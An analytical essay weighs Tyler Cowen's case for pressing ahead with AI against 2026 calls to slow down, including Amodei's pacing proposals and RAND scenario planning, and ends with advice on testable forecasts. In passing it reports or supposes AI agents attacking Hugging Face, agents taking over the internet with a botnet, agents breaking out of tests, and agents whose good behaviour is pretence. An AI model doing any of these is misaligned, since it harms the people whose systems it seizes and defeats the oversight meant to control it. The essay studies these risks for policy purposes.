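### Cowen's case for going ahead

In the Marginal Revolution post that set out his radical agnosticism, Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway, and that people can choose only whether they get something in return for losing it.

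Cowen expects AI to bring immense benefits, help with other threats to human survival and prolong American dominance a little. If America waits, he expects people to face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, because governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

The old stability is plausibly ending, but that doesn't make the remaining options equally risky. A family whose house is flooding has to leave, but waiting for a boat may be safer than swimming. Cowen can conclude that "we should take the plunge" only if he also believes that delay would achieve little or make things worse. That belief is a forecast of how researchers would use the time and what China would do meanwhile, and his agnosticism means he can't be confident in it.

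He bases his forecast about cooperation on cases where it failed. A different set of cases would include the 1963 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

Cowen has made other specific forecasts. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by the government, make up a large part of the American economy and will be slow to adopt AI. In mid-2026, he saw "a clear path for further progress" in AI. He may be right about both. If AI spreads slowly, people will have more time to correct mistakes, which is a good reason to go ahead, but one that depends on the forecast.

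Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that most of the investment advice he has heard from this group was optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. Cowen's challenge is a fair test of what people believe about the speed of AI progress, but it tests their beliefs about extinction poorly because nobody would be alive to profit from a correct prediction.

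### The case for buying time

Advocates of precaution instead see the same uncertainty as a reason to delay. If a delay proves unnecessary, companies can still build the AI a year or two later, but nobody can undo an extinction. They conclude that a government should wait if it expects to learn something useful in the meantime, even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

This assumes that waiting does no irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would mean 12 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive today, the delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.15 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept the delay for a smaller reduction, but they still have to forecast that it will lower the risk.

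Sarma and colleagues point out that safety rules can also do harm that is harder to see, by favouring large companies over start-ups and discouraging useful research, and that nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. They add that if any small chance of disaster is enough to justify precaution, it can justify almost any amount.

Some advocates of a pause state their forecasts openly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, the case for a pause is overwhelming, but that case rests on his forecast, not on general uncertainty.

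The essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes much less. It argues that AI will probably bring more change in a short time than there has been since our species began, that people can't steer such a change precisely, and that the result could therefore be very bad for humanity. But Narayanan and Kapoor would still deny the first premise.

The essay's advice depends less on that premise. It recommends understanding the technology as deeply as possible, preserving peace and the rule of law, and having governments and companies that respond sensibly to surprises. People would want all of this even if AI turned out to have no effect.

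### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains how he changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

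He gave two reasons for acting now. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others can check whether the companies keep their promises.
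2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that the American government might have to exempt them from competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific rivals sometimes can. The same article contrasts the biologists at Asilomar with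 Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

The results so far only partly support Cowen's doubts about cooperation. A Rest of World headline, which Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, reported that China had rejected Amodei's call. But the American government also took steps that autumn to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This falls far short of an agreed slowdown but is more than Cowen expected.

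ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cautions that METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. It also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make runaway progress less likely.

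On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That describes how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but whether it was worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the model.

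Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait would hardly slow research at today's speed, since it adds only about 8% if a new generation of models takes six months to build. But if AI could eventually build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would limit it to 24 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. People might still be unable to understand a new model in 14 days, or even in 90.

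Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the regulators who would control it, and that the largest companies would write the rules. If he is right, a delay could do harm even if researchers used the time well.

Amodei rejects a complete halt. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "with the right choices", people can make the risks "very small". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that he asserts this instead of arguing for it, which is fair, at least about the opening of Amodei's essay. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on a forecast that careful work will succeed. Cowen's case for going ahead also relies on a forecast, in his case that waiting won't work.

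### Preparing for several futures

Planners can prepare for more than one of these forecasts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at about its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI accelerates AI research.

In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They ask whether it is plausible, how much it would matter and whether anyone is ready.

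Some preparations are useful in almost any scenario, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. Others depend on how fast AI progresses, and the review matches them to different kinds of evidence. Security rules should be based on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a deadly virus is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can be based on actual job losses, but governments have to start preparing early because the programmes take years to set up.

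The review also recommends observable triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "led" kept rising as fast as it did from February to August 2026, it would pass half in about February 2027. But "led" may not mean the same as "automated", so people need to define what counts as automated before the share reaches half.

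According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed another indicator, *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that, on average, does no better than guessing among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Companies could publish this number and agree to limit how fast it falls. However, perplexity could miss gains from the further training that models receive after learning to predict text.

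Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic triggers. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any great change in policy, and nobody can foresee exactly what response a future threshold will need. But a government can easily ignore a trigger that commits it to nothing. It could at least promise to hold a public review within a month of the threshold being passed.

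The review's figures need checking against their sources. Language models wrote most of the first draft, although the researchers directed, reviewed and fact-checked it. One of the review's tables puts leading models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, while an earlier chapter gives one model a score of roughly 85%. The review also misdescribes the question about automating all occupations in the survey of AI researchers. These errors don't affect the advice about scenarios. More seriously, as the researchers acknowledge, many of the preparations would come too late if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

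RAND went further in September with a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action". In *Import AI 473* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises RAND's view that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows the best course. That includes developing ways to verify international agreements and preparing emergency plans. A government can choose later whether to agree to a slowdown only if it has the means to verify that others are complying.

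### What humility asks of a forecaster

Someone who is unsure about the outcome of human-level AI can still make a useful forecast. Cowen's claim that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad" illustrates what a useful forecast requires.

The outcome needs a definition that people can check. World life expectancy is about 73 years, and at its recent pace it would reach about 83 by 2060, so a forecaster who expects AI to do a lot of good might choose 90. She also has to say which disasters would outweigh that good. The forecast then needs its conditions, a range of probabilities, and the evidence that would change it. One version, with invented numbers that Cowen would have to replace with his own, is:

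If human-level AI exists by 2040 and no law has slowed its development, there is a 40% to 75% chance that by 2060 world life expectancy is at least 90, AI has not killed more than a tenth of humanity, and people still control their governments. If AI agents are still breaking out of tests in 2030, the range falls to 20% to 50%. If by 2030 new drugs are passing clinical trials at three times today's rate, the range rises to 55% to 85%.

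This forecast is less stirring than the original, but it can be tested. To decide about a delay, a government would also need a forecast of the same outcome for a world in which companies had waited two years.

Unwelcome claims need the same treatment. Amodei warned that agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, he could say that the agents were capable of it but didn't try. He could rule out that explanation by naming a test, such as whether agents can seize half the computers in a sealed imitation of the internet and hold them for a week.

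A forecaster can use arithmetic to check whether she weighs evidence even-handedly. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's agents will misbehave seriously, which would raise her probability to 40%. Good behaviour would have to lower it to about 11%, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%. If she would dismiss good behaviour as pretence and stay at 20%, she also has to stay at 20% if the agents misbehave. Likewise, an optimist who would dismiss every incident as a teething problem can't count a year without incidents as evidence of safety.
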